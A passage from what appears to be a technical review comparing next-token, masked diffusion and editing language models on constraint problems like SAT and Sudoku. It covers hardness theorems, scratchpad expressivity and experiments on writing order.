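- #P contains the matching counting problems, such as how many feasible rosters exist.
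- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time program for it would give us one for every problem in NP, and #P-hard means the same for #P. SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true, is NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time program solves SAT for every formula, and the hardness results below matter only if that belief is correct.

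### A first token that depends on every solution

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) studies texts that consist of a logical formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, with all such assignments equally likely. A program can easily check a finished text by putting the values into the formula. But a next-token model must give the probability of the first bit after reading only the formula. For example, "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃" is satisfied by three of its eight possible assignments, 010, 100 and 110 (1 means true and 0 means false). Two of the three start with 1, so the first bit is 1 with probability 2/3. We found this probability by listing every solution.

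A large formula has far too many assignments to list and may have no solution at all. For their proof, Lin and colleagues add a new variable, y, at the front and build a formula that an assignment can satisfy in two ways:

- y and all the other variables are false, or
- y is true and the other variables satisfy the original formula.

For our example, the solutions are now 0000, 1010, 1100 and 1110, so the first bit is 1 with probability 3/4. This probability is above 0 exactly when the original formula has a solution, because otherwise 0000 is the only solution left. A model that computed it in polynomial time would therefore solve SAT in polynomial time, before generating any of the answer.

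The theorem holds for any amount of training data and computation, even if the number of parameters grows polynomially with the length of the text. This requires a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which is that no polynomial-sized set of stored hints would make all NP problems solvable in polynomial time. A model could avoid this limit by storing the answers in a table, but the table would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

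Approximate probabilities are hard to compute too. Suppose we add seven variables that can take any value when y is true and must be false otherwise. Each solution with y true becomes 128 solutions. If the original formula has a solution, the first bit is 0 with probability at most 1/129, and if it has none, that probability is 1. A model whose estimates were always right to within a factor of ten would give at most 0.08 in the first case and at least 0.1 in the second, so its estimate would still show whether the original formula has a solution.

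Lin and colleagues also prove that if a next-token model gives every text a nonzero probability, as ordinary language models do, it must rank some invalid text at least as high as a valid one. The proof compares texts about different formulas, and the valid one may be much longer, so it doesn't show that a model must misrank two answers to the same puzzle.

### What whole-answer scoring gains

A model that scores finished texts can handle this example easily. Lin and colleagues describe a small network with one unit for each possible clause. Reading the formula switches on the units for its clauses, and reading the assignment switches off the units for the clauses it satisfies. If any unit is still on at the end, the network gives the text a score of zero.

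This is good theoretical support for LeCun's preference for energy-based models. It also shows that the next-token model Blondel and colleagues matched to each energy may need more than polynomial time to compute its probabilities. The energy-based model has a cost of its own, though, as the comparison by Lin and colleagues shows:

| Kind of model | Compact parameters | Fast scoring of a finished text | Fast generation |
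|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | yes | yes | yes |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no |
| Next-token with hidden working | yes | no | yes |
| Stored table of answers | no | yes | yes |

The ordinary next-token model has all three advantages, and in exchange there are distributions it cannot represent.

For someone who needs a roster, generation matters more than scoring, and the difficulty of generating solutions has little to do with writing from left to right. If a procedure could read any formula and draw its solutions uniformly at random in polynomial time, it could be run on the formula with the added y. Whenever the original formula had a solution, each draw would start with 1 with probability at least one half, so a few draws would almost certainly be enough to decide SAT. This argument doesn't depend on the order in which the procedure fills in the bits or on whether it revises them,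 so it applies equally to masked diffusion, energy-based search and solvers.

### Putting the working before the answer

The first-token argument no longer holds if a model can write hidden working first. To produce formulas that have a solution, for example, a model can write a random assignment and then a formula which that assignment satisfies, and a program can delete the assignment. Every token is easy to choose, and the possible visible texts are exactly the satisfiable formulas. The program that made the ZebraLogic puzzles also started from a solution, filling in a grid before it listed any clues. Lin and colleagues show that hidden tokens after the visible text would add no power.

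When a user supplies the problem, the model can't choose the solution first. But it can still put working between the problem and the answer. For "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃", it could guess assignments at random and check each one:

1. Try 001. x₃ is true, so this fails.
2. Try 110. Both parts hold.
3. The answer is 110.

Each token is now a coin flip, a simple check or a copy. All three solutions are equally likely to come up first, so the answer starts with 1 exactly two thirds of the time, even though the model never calculates that probability. The theorem limits how much computation can come before the first bit of the answer, and a scratchpad removes that limit.

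It doesn't remove the need for the computation. Our formula takes 2.7 guesses on average, but one with 50 variables and a single solution would take about 10¹⁵. A smarter search would usually need far fewer steps, but if the usual assumptions hold, no method needs only a polynomial number of steps for every formula.

### Finding the most probable text

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, start from a model whose next-token probabilities are easy to compute and ask what a program can do with it. For any formula with m variables, they construct a next-token model that works like this:

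1. It writes m bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. If the bits satisfy the formula, it writes an end marker.
3. If they don't, it writes one of two extra symbols with equal probability, and then the end marker.

For "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃", this gives 13 possible texts:

| Kind of text | Number of texts | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfying assignment, end marker | 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
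| other assignment, extra symbol, end marker | 10 | 1/16 | 5/8 |

Each assignment has probability 1/8, but if an assignment does not satisfy the formula, its probability is split between two texts. The most probable text therefore contains a solution if one exists. A program that always found the most probable text would solve SAT, so finding that text is NP-hard.

Greedy decoding has no basis for choosing the first three bits here, because each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before. Beam search also has no basis for choosing which beginnings to keep until it reaches the fourth token, and by then it may have dropped every solution. Keeping two beginnings was enough for Ann, Ben and Cal, but no fixed number is always enough for Pachet and Roy's models.

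Their second result is about conditioning, which means sampling only the texts that meet some requirement while keeping their relative probabilities. Suppose we require exactly four tokens, including the end marker. Only the three satisfying assignments produce texts of that length. To turn their probabilities of 1/8 into probabilities that add up to 1, we have to divide by their total, 3/8, which is the normalising constant. In general,

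normalising constant = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2ᵐ

Anyone who can compute this constant can multiply it by 2ᵐ and get the number of solutions, so computing it exactly is #P-hard.

A program that conditions the model token by token needs a similar total for each possible next token. In the example, texts of the right length that start with 1 have a total probability of 2/8, and those that start with 0 have 1/8, so the first bit should be 1 with probability 2/3. The unconditioned model gives it probability 1/2. A decoding program that only blocks tokens that immediately break the length rule would leave that probability at 1/2. It could then write 001 and get stuck, because the model never puts an end marker after 001.

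Many ordinary requests have this form. Pachet and Roy mention writing a line of exactly twelve syllables and filling a gap between a fixed beginning and ending. Continuing from a fixed beginning is easy. Conditioning is also easy for simple models whose state holds only limited information about the text so far, because a program can compute the totals for each possible state.

Pachet and Roy call the difficulty "a structural computational obstacle" for plain autoregressive generation. That fairly describes conditioning an arbitrary model, but it isn't evidence that generating text in another order would be better, since the normalising constant would be 3/8 in any order. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for every next-token model. But Pachet and Roy build a new model for each formula, so the theorem doesn't show that conditioning any particular trained model is hard. They also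 say that language models often come close to meeting such requirements and that outside search helps a lot.

### What a longer scratchpad can compute

These hardness results apply to any network that takes polynomial time per token. A Transformer has a tighter limit because it has a fixed number of layers. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a Transformer without a scratchpad can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is.

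TC⁰ probably excludes some constraint problems that can be solved without guessing. In one, every constraint is a rule such as "if A and B are true, then C is true", and a program can solve the problem by applying the rules until nothing new follows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists it among the problems that a Transformer cannot solve in a single pass, unless TC⁰ turns out to equal P. Long chains of deduction are therefore probably enough to make direct answering fail on large inputs.

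A scratchpad fixes this. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a Transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, using one token of working for each step. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. The Transformer never stores the tape. Each token records only what changed: the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find out what the current square contains, the Transformer

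1. adds up all the moves so far to find the current position,
2. finds the last time the machine was at that position, and
3. reads the symbol it wrote there.

In principle, attention can reconstruct the current Sudoku grid exactly at every step, even from a long transcript full of cancelled digits. This is relevant to the objection that a model has to do this reconstruction.

The amount of working determines how much the model can compute:

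| Tokens of working for an input of length n | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | hardly more than with none |
| about n | every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once, and some others |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | anything a computer can solve |

Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens, about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens, would help. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T intermediate tokens let a Transformer evaluate any circuit with T gates.

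The last row means that next-token models with an unlimited scratchpad are Turing-complete, so they can carry out any computation. Earlier proofs used an idealised form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof for the softmax attention that real models use. Writing from left to right therefore doesn't make any solvable constraint problem impossible for a model that can work for long enough.

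The scratchpad may have to be very long, though. The fourth row also gives an upper limit, because an ordinary program needs roughly n² + t² steps to simulate a Transformer that writes t tokens. So if P ≠ NP, a scratchpad of polynomial length isn't enough to solve every SAT formula.

### Writing in any order

*On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that masked diffusion models can save much time by filling many blanks in one step. For example, a masked diffusion model can decide whether two points in a graph of size n are connected in about log n steps, while a next-token model needs about n. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), another formal study, also presents parallel generation as the main advantage of these models.

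Yang and colleagues show that any-order generation does not by itself add computational power. They compare an any-order model with a left-to-right model when both fill one position per step and use a network without a causal mask, whose input is padded with blanks to full length. The left-to-right model can reproduce everything the any-order model does by writing each token's position along with the token. If the any-order model fills the three-slot puzzle with Ben in slot 3, Ann in slot 1 and Cal in slot 2, the left-to-right model writes "3 Ben 1 Ann 2 Cal". A few extra layers use attention to put the entries back in their places, and the text at most doubles in length.

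Shah and colleagues used the same idea by having a next-token model write the row, column and digit of each Sudoku cell. But the theorem does not cover a model that has to write bare answers in a fixed order, as LLaMA did in the comparison by Jeon and colleagues. The theorem is consistent with LLaDA's large lead in that comparison, and suggests that a different output format could have reduced the lead.

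### Space, time and erasing

Next-token and masked diffusion models that cannot erase need longer texts for longer computations. Yang and colleagues show this for masked diffusion by counting operations. If the text has S positions, one pass through the network takes about S² operations, because every position attends to every other. Each pass fills at least one blank, so there are at most S passes, and at most about S³ operations in total. A computation of 10¹² operations therefore needs at least about 10,000 positions, and an exponentially long search needs an exponentially long text. A similar limit holds for next-token models.

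The bound no longer applies when a model can reuse positions. Yang and colleagues let a masked diffusion model remask tokens, insert blanks and delete blanks. To overwrite a token, the model inserts a blank next to it, fills the blank while remasking the old token, and then deletes the old position. They prove that the text then needs to be only about as long as the memory the computation needs. With a polynomial number of positions, such a model can solve every problem in PSPACE, while standard masked diffusion and ordinary next-token models with the same number of positions can solve only problems in P.

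A transcript of a backtracking search over 100 yes-or-no variables could, in the worst case, contain about 10³⁰ failed attempts if it keeps them all. Erasing them reduces the space needed at any moment to a few hundred tokens, enough to record the current values and which of them are guesses.

The time stays the same, and at a million attempts per second, 10³⁰ attempts would take about 40 quadrillion years. When Yang and colleagues say that many NP-hard problems become solvable, they mean with a manageable amount of memory but possibly an exponential number of steps. The memory saving doesn't depend on any-order writing, since PENCIL writes from left to right and also saves memory by erasing.

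Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *LED* that masked diffusion with a logarithmic number of steps stays within TC⁰, even if it can write tokens in any order and attend in both directions, as long as it works on blocks of a fixed size. They also prove that a diffusion model that can repeatedly overwrite its tokens reaches NC¹, a class that includes evaluating nested true-or-false expressions and is probably larger than TC⁰. However, the second model gets polynomially many steps, so overwriting isn't the only difference between the two. A next-token model with that many steps could solve everything in P, which includes NC¹. The advantage of overwriting is that it needs only a constant-size workspace.

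Inserting tokens can also make a global constraint easier to satisfy. In one example from Yang and colleagues, symbols come in pairs that cancel when they are next to each other, in either order, and a string is valid if everything in it cancels. If A is the partner of a and B is the partner of b, the string "abBA" is valid because bB cancels, and then aA does. A model that inserts each symbol beside its partner can produce every valid string and never produces an invalid one. A left-to-right model can always complete what it has written, but before stopping it has to check that everything so far cancels. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a Transformer that writes the string directly can't do this for all lengths, though one with a scratchpad could.

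### Experiments with editing models

Yang and colleagues trained their editing model on only 100 Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 99.28% of the test puzzles. In their comparison, the best earlier next-token model solved 87.18% and the best earlier any-order model solved 89.49%, though both had trained on 1.8 million puzzles.

A backtracking program solved each of the 100 puzzles, and the researchers recorded every change it made to the grid, about 25,000 per puzzle and 2.5 million in all. Each cell had a digit, a colour showing which guess it depended on, and a marker for guesses and dead ends. The training data therefore showed the model which cells to fill, where to guess, when it had reached a contradiction and which cells to clear. The earlier models had learned only from solved grids, which contained no wrong guesses.

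A fairer comparison for the editing model is the next-token model of Giannoulis and colleagues, which also learned from a backtracking program's transcripts and reached 99.5% on the earlier next-token model's test set. Most of the 12-point gap in the Sudoku result could therefore come from the training data. The editing model does show that a network can learn to backtrack by remasking, working on one grid of fixed size instead of a growing transcript.

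An experiment with graphs controls better for differences in training. Each model receives a directed graph and must remove the fewest connections needed to cut every route from one given node to another. The constraint is global because whether a connection must be removed depends on all the routes. The researchers trained both models on 100,000 graphs and the same solving procedure. The editing model changed the graph directly, while the next-token model wrote the procedure as a list of edits, each with its operation, position and new value.

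| Nodes in the graph | Next-token, correct (%) | Editing, correct (%) | Next-token, average tokens | Editing, average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.32 | 100 | 932 | 56 |
| 5 | 43.04 | 100 | 1,375 | 81 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 100 | 2,083 | 114 |
| 10 | not reported | 99.92 | 4,915 | 270 |

The next-token model failed on graphs with only six nodes. It had to work out the current graph from all the edits so far, and each insertion or deletion shifts the positions of everything after it. Yang and colleagues prove, assuming an unproved conjecture about the task's difficulty, that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always keep track of such a list. They acknowledge that a next-token model could do so if it periodically wrote out the current state. The experiment did not test that, so the failure may come from the list format as much as from writing left to right.

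They also trained an editing model with about 200 parameters to solve parity, the problem of deciding whether a list of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. The model looks at the first two entries, deletes any zeros or a pair of ones, and repeats. After training on lists of length two, it was right on lists of any length, while a much larger next-token model failed on lists longer than those it had trained on. Because it can delete entries, the editing model only needs to consider two at a time.

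### From the theorems to actual puzzles

All of these theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit. An ordinary Sudoku always has 81 cells, so none of them rules out a network that solves every ordinary Sudoku in one pass, although the network might have to be enormous. Sudoku is NP-hard only in a generalised version where the grid can be any size.

The hardness results are also about the worst case. A problem can be NP-hard even if nearly all the examples people encounter are easy, and random Sudokus usually need only one good guess. Lin and colleagues say they don't know whether their limit applies to most distributions of this kind or only to unusual ones. Solvers such as CP-SAT and Gurobi can take exponential time on some inputs, as can a language model using a scratchpad, but they do well on many practical schedules because these are easier than the worst case. NP-hardness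 applies to every polynomial-time method, so when a solver succeeds where a language model fails, the reason must be how efficiently each searches those particular problems.

Theorems about what a model can't compute also apply to trained models if their assumptions hold, since training can't find parameters that don't exist. Theorems about what a model can compute show only that suitable parameters exist, and training can fail to find them, as it did on some of the longer path-star graphs. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results do not imply that Transformers can learn to use a scratchpad effectively, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the proofs to trained models a central challenge for the field.

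## Experiments that separate writing order from other causes

The theorems leave open how much writing order matters for the models people train in practice. Giving a diffusion model and a next-token model the same puzzles doesn't settle this, because either kind can do better. In *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of similar size on 50 Sudokus and had them fill in 100 others without written reasoning. Dream-7B, a diffusion model, solved 80 after ten passes through the training puzzles, while Qwen3-8B, a next-token model, solved 55 after 50 passes. But on ZebraLogic, with no fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 37.5% and Dream-7B scored 4.4%.

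We can't learn much about writing order from either result, because the two kinds of model also differ in their attention and training objective, as LLaMA and LLaDA did in the comparison by Jeon and colleagues. They also differ in how much they compute per step. A next-token model can reuse its earlier results, so it processes about 81 tokens to write a Sudoku grid. A diffusion model that fills one cell per step processes all 81 cells each time, or 6,561 in total. Dream-7B also started ahead of Qwen3-8B, solving nine of the test Sudokus before fine-tuning, while Qwen3-8B solved none.

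A test of writing order should fill one blank at a time and change as little else as possible. Filling several blanks in one step would add another difference between the conditions, because the model chooses those tokens independently. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works worst where the tokens depend closely on one another.

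### The same model in different orders

Researchers can change a diffusion model's writing order without retraining it. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, with the Sudoku and zebra puzzles that Shah and colleagues had used for their next-token models. The diffusion models had 6 million parameters for Sudoku and 19 million for zebra puzzles, compared with 42 million for the next-token models.

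| Model and writing order | Sudoku (%) | Zebra (%) | Harder Sudoku (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, no order supplied in training | 9.7 | 80.3 | not reported |
| Next-token, trained on the solver's order | 87.2 | 91.2 | 32.6 |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.9 | 76.9 | 3.6 |
| Diffusion, highest probability first | 18.5 | 98.5 | 9.4 |
| Diffusion, clearest margin first | 89.5 | 98.3 | 49.9 |

The three diffusion results for Sudoku come from one trained model, so its improvement from 6.9% to 89.5% is due to the writing order alone. In random order, it did slightly worse than the next-token model that had no order supplied. Being able to write in any order helps little on these puzzles unless the program also has a good way to choose the order.

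The margin rule subtracts the second-highest probability in each cell from the highest, then fills the cell with the largest difference. Suppose the model gives 3 a probability of 0.48 and 7 a probability of 0.46 in one cell. In another cell, it gives 5 a probability of 0.45 and no other digit more than 0.15. A program that goes by the highest probability fills the first cell. The margin rule fills the second, because its margin is at least 0.30 and the first cell's is only 0.02.

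Kim and colleagues argue that the margin is a better measure of uncertainty when several digits compete, as often happens in Sudoku. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the model's probabilities were accurate, the first cell would still be the slightly safer guess, at 48% against 45%. Choosing by margin probably helps because this small model's probabilities are unreliable, or because some wrong guesses cause more errors in later cells than others do. Its advantage is also not general. It made no real difference on zebra puzzles, and He and colleagues reached 80.2% on the same Sudoku collection with a larger diffusion model that chose cells by highest probability.

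The harder Sudokus are those Shah and colleagues left out of their training data. Solving them takes either a strategy the models never saw in training or guessing and backtracking. Both kinds of model did much worse on them, but the diffusion model's performance fell less. Kim and colleagues think this is because it had trained on far more patterns of blanks and so learned more about Sudoku. If they are right, the 17-point gap on the harder puzzles comes at least partly from the training objective.

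As in the original experiments by Shah and colleagues, supplying the solver's order made the next-token model far more accurate on Sudoku, even though it still wrote its text from left to right.

### Predicting the cells that come later

When a diffusion model fills one cell, it also computes predictions for all the other blanks, and the program discards those predictions. He et al. call these other blanks "latent tokens" and suspected that predicting them helps the model fill the current cell. The right digit for one Sudoku cell depends on what can go in the others, and attention lets the network use its partial results for those cells when it predicts this one.

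To test this, they gave a left-to-right writer the same advantage. Their model, AR-MTP, has no causal mask. Its input is the correct beginning of an answer followed by blanks, and it learns to predict every blank:

loss = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, blanks), with i running from t to the end

If i could only equal t, this would be the ordinary next-token loss. At test time, the program keeps only the prediction for the leftmost blank, writes it and runs the model again. AR-MTP therefore fills the cells in the same order as an ordinary next-token model.

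He and colleagues compared four methods on four tasks, using networks of the same size for each task (about 21 million parameters for the Sudoku and zebra puzzles). None of the models had a scratchpad, and the diffusion models filled one blank per step. In adaptive order, the program compared eight of the remaining blanks and filled the one with the highest probability.

| Model | Sudoku puzzles (%) | Zebra puzzles (%) | Countdown (%) | New Sudoku grids (%) |
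|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 | 27.4 |
| AR-MTP, left to right | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 | 78.3 |
| Diffusion, random order | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 | 40.5 |
| Diffusion, adaptive order | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 | 86.4 |

(In the last column, the model had no clues and only had to produce a valid grid.)

AR-MTP solved nearly ten times as many Sudoku puzzles as the next-token model while writing in the same order. This gain accounts for 48 of the 75 points between the next-token model and the best diffusion result. The other 27 points separate AR-MTP's left-to-right writing from the diffusion model's adaptive order. On zebra puzzles, AR-MTP gained 14 points over the next-token model, and the step to adaptive order added 28. Joint prediction therefore explains roughly two thirds of the gap on Sudoku and one third on zebra puzzles.

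This division is rough because each comparison changes more than one thing. AR-MTP differs from the next-token model in its attention, its objective and the amount of computation per step. The diffusion model also learns to fill scattered blanks, while AR-MTP is trained only on blanks at the end.

He and colleagues ran a control that separates some of these changes, though only on a much larger task, producing 36×36 Sudoku grids. They trained versions of AR-MTP that predict only a limited number of upcoming cells. The control has the same network and the same upcoming blanks in its input, but its loss counts only the next cell. The control got worse as the number of blanks grew, so the extra computation and two-way attention are not enough to produce the benefit. AR-MTP got better, and came close to the diffusion model when it predicted 128 cells at a time. The benefit therefore depends on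 training the network to predict the later cells. This agrees with the 3-SAT experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which predicting several tokens ahead helped a model that still wrote one at a time.

The control measured how close the grids came to being valid, because completely valid grids were hard for every model to produce. For each of the 108 rows, columns and blocks, He and colleagues calculated the share of the 36 numbers that was missing and added up the shares. Joint prediction also had a drawback in training. With only eight cells, AR-MTP did worse than the ordinary next-token model, which they attribute to the efficiency of next-token training. An ordinary model learns from every position of an example in one pass, while AR-MTP learns from one cut-off point at a time.

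### Order and joint prediction together

Another experiment by He and colleagues removed joint prediction from diffusion models. In the altered version, a blank can draw on the filled cells but not on other blanks, so the network works out each cell separately. Together with the two writing orders, this gives four combinations:

| Writing order | Can blanks draw on one another? | Sudoku (%) | Zebra (%) | Countdown (%) |
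|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | no | 4.1 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| random | yes | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| adaptive | no | 68.1 | 71.5 | 18.4 |
| adaptive | yes | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |

On Sudoku, adaptive order adds at least 64 points, while joint prediction adds 8 to 12. On Countdown, each adds about nine. Joint prediction had the larger share on Sudoku in the earlier division because that division started from a model that writes from left to right. This one starts from a model that writes in random order, which does far worse on Sudoku even with joint prediction (12.1%, compared with 53.6% for AR-MTP). This may be because AR-MTP trains on a single order, while diffusion training has to cover every order.

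So writing order doesn't account for a fixed share of the failures. A model can do fairly well with either advantage alone. On the two kinds of logic puzzle, AR-MTP and the diffusion model without joint prediction scored between 54% and 72%, while the model with both scored 80% and 97%.

He and colleagues also varied the number of latent tokens in a single trained diffusion model by changing only how the program arranged the blanks. More latent tokens usually helped. But a model trained on Sudoku puzzles showed no strong trend, while one trained to produce complete grids got steadily better at solving puzzles with more latent tokens. They leave explaining this difference to future work.

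These models are tiny by current standards, and each learned one kind of puzzle. They also had to answer directly. The next-token model that Giannoulis and colleagues trained to guess and backtrack in writing solved 98.9% of random Sudokus, so the 5.5% here measures what a small model can do without writing out intermediate steps.

### Learning which cell to fill next

Choosing the cell with the highest probability or the clearest margin considers only the next step. A cell that is easy now may reveal little about the rest, while a slightly harder one may settle several others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, therefore trained a small extra network to choose the order, while leaving the diffusion model itself unchanged. They scored each order by how probable the model finds the correct answer when the cells appear in that order:

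score = Σₜ log p(correct value of cell iₜ | correct values of cells i₁, …, iₜ₋₁)

Here i₁, i₂ and so on are the cells in the order the network chose them. Reinforcement learning then favours orders with higher scores.

For the three-slot puzzle, the model from the first section would get the same score in every order. From left to right, its probabilities for Ann, Cal and Ben are 0.45, 0.89 and 1. If the program starts with Ben in the last slot, they are 0.65, 0.62 and 1. Both products are 0.40, as the chain rule requires, because the model's predictions all come from one table of probabilities. The predictions of real diffusion models do not all match a single table, so some orders score better than others. Xu and colleagues also note that every order would be equally good by this measure for a perfect diffusion model.

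They tested the method on Sudoku with a diffusion model of about a billion parameters:

| How the program chose the next cell | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| at random | 62.7 |
| order based on human solving strategies | 76.6 |
| clearest margin | 80.0 |
| most concentrated probabilities | 81.0 |
| highest probability | 82.0 |
| learned order | 91.8 |

Only the order changed, so the ten-point gain over the best simple rule is good evidence that those rules are not optimal. The learned order tends to start with cells where only one digit fits and leave ambiguous regions for later. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) also reports that a learned order beats the usual rules on Sudoku and 3-SAT.

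The human order did worse than choosing by highest probability, although each of its steps should follow from the cells already filled. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the diffusion model on one order at a time, which raised accuracy from 76.6% to 97.8% with the human order and from 91.8% to 97.5% with the learned order. The human order was therefore a good one that the model had not been trained to follow. An order that does badly in one of these experiments may only be a poor match for the model's training.

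Xu and colleagues report that the learned order agrees with the human one more than the simple rules do, but their figures can't all be right. They report an average agreement of 0.735 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but also say that agreement was above zero on only 59% of the puzzles. Even if agreement were perfect on those puzzles, the average could not exceed 0.59.

Scores from different Sudoku studies are also hard to compare. Random order solved 62.7% of the puzzles in this study, 12.1% in He and colleagues' and 6.9% in Kim and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues used a much larger model and a different collection of puzzles. Kim and colleagues note that a 6-million-parameter diffusion model had solved 100% of another team's Sudokus by choosing cells by highest probability. The same rule solved 18.5% of the puzzles in their own study.

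### Writing the whole answer at once

Order matters so much in these experiments partly because standard masked diffusion never changes a cell after filling it. *Breaking Diffusion* (Yu, Byun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of order by having a model rewrite a complete draft. The training inputs are solved grids with some digits replaced by random ones. The wrong digits are not marked, and the model has to predict the correct digit for every cell.

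To solve a puzzle, the model starts from random digits, rewrites all the cells together several times, and then scores the draft by how well each digit fits the clues and the rest of the grid. The model also sees the digit it is scoring, and most digits it saw in training may have been correct, so the score could be biased towards the digit already there. Suppose the rest of the grid favours another digit by five to one, but a visible digit is ten times as likely to appear if it is correct. The model would then favour the visible digit by two to one. Yu and colleagues divide out this advantage before adding up the scores. In each later round, the program scrambles part of the best draft, lets the model rewrite it, and keeps the new version only if its score is better.

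The 6-million-parameter model solved 93.9% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, 28.4 percentage points more than the best diffusion model in the comparison. Because the model can revise every cell, the result supports revision more than any particular writing order. The training also changed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of revision. It also doesn't show that revision needs a sophisticated model, since CRAM solved almost all of these puzzles with a table of penalties and trial and error.

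### Where left-to-right order helps

On ordinary text, the evidence favours writing from left to right. Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of causal Transformer on text with its tokens in different orders, and replaced a common position encoding that favours left-to-right order. With the same amount of computation, a random order still gave worse predictions than the natural one, and orders closer to the natural one did better than random ones. They found the same pattern within a single diffusion model, whose average loss was 3.17 when it predicted text from left to right and 3.25 when it did so in random order.

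They also show why learning every order can be hard. Suppose a text first gives each node of a graph a random colour, then states for various pairs of nodes whether their colours differ. In that order every token is easy to predict, because the model either picks a colour at random or compares two colours it can see. But diffusion training also hides the colours and leaves some comparisons visible. The model then has to find colours that fit all those comparisons, which is a constraint satisfaction problem.

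For such texts, Kim and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can solve a sizeable share of these training problems, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics. With five colours, the hard cases occur when each node has an average of about 13 to 16 neighbours known to have a different colour. Below that range, the comparisons contain too little information, and above it, efficient methods succeed. These problems do not arise in next-token training when the text is in the right order.

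A diffusion model can often avoid hard predictions by choosing which tokens to write first. In one test, 100 tokens held random values, and each of 200 others recorded whether three of those values were all equal. Guessing would get 75% of the records right. The diffusion model got 62.8% right when it wrote the tokens in random order and 88.9% when it started with those it was most certain about.

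*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared next-token and diffusion models with matched architectures on three tasks. On Sudoku, the diffusion models outperformed the next-token models, which failed. When the task was to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it, next-token models learned reliably but standard diffusion models did not. On path-star graphs, diffusion models had an advantage in planning, but their results varied widely between training runs.

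Wang and colleagues then combined the two orders in a model called Jigsaw, which divides the answer into blocks, fills the highest-confidence block first, and writes from left to right within each block. It was as stable as a next-token model on the linear task and still performed well on Sudoku. A model can therefore use the order that suits each part of an answer. A similar approach might help with rosters, although they didn't test it on any.

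### The flexibility trap

*The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument against free order. It tested three diffusion models, including LLaDA, on mathematics and programming problems, using the same trained model with two writing orders. In one, the program always filled the leftmost blank. In the other, it chose blanks by confidence within blocks of 32 tokens.

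Free order was competitive with left-to-right order on a single attempt, and in many cases better. Left-to-right order did better when Ni and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of many attempts was right. This measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while a second has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first scores 50% however many attempts it gets, while the second scores 10% with one attempt and about 97% with 32.

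LLaDA had 1,024 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. It solved 21.3% of the problems only when writing from left to right, and 0.6% only when it could choose the order. The share of problems it solved at least once also fell steadily as larger blocks gave it more freedom over the order.

Ni and colleagues explain this by looking at which tokens the program postponed. They were often words such as "Therefore" and "Since", where an argument could go in several directions. A left-to-right model must choose one there, so different attempts explore different arguments. In free order, the program tends to write easier later tokens first, and when it returns to the connecting word, only one choice still fits.

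Part of the narrowing may come from the confidence rule rather than from free order. Suppose two blanks are independent, so the order of filling them doesn't matter, and each has an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B. Ordinary sampling writes A in both 64% of the time. LLaDA's standard decoding samples a value for each blank, keeps the one with the higher probability, and then samples the other blank again. The first value it keeps is B only if both samples were B, which happens 4% of the time. It therefore writes A in both blanks about 77% of the time (0.96 × 0.8), making rare answers rarer.

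The researchers also used left-to-right order during reinforcement learning, where a model can learn only from the correct answers it produces. LLaDA solved 89.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, which compares well with more complicated methods that preserve free order. It kept its two-way attention throughout training and could still fill several blanks at once afterwards.

These findings are consistent with the Sudoku results. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that other orders work better on Sudoku and zebra puzzles, and they limit their claim to general reasoning such as mathematics and programming. In those subjects, diffusion models often stay close to left-to-right order. Zhong and colleagues measured the order in which a 100-billion-parameter diffusion model wrote its answers, on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right. Mathematics, reasoning and programming tasks all scored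 above 0.8 within blocks, but on Sudoku they found that diffusion models tended to fill the easier cells first.

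## How much longer reasoning and added search recover

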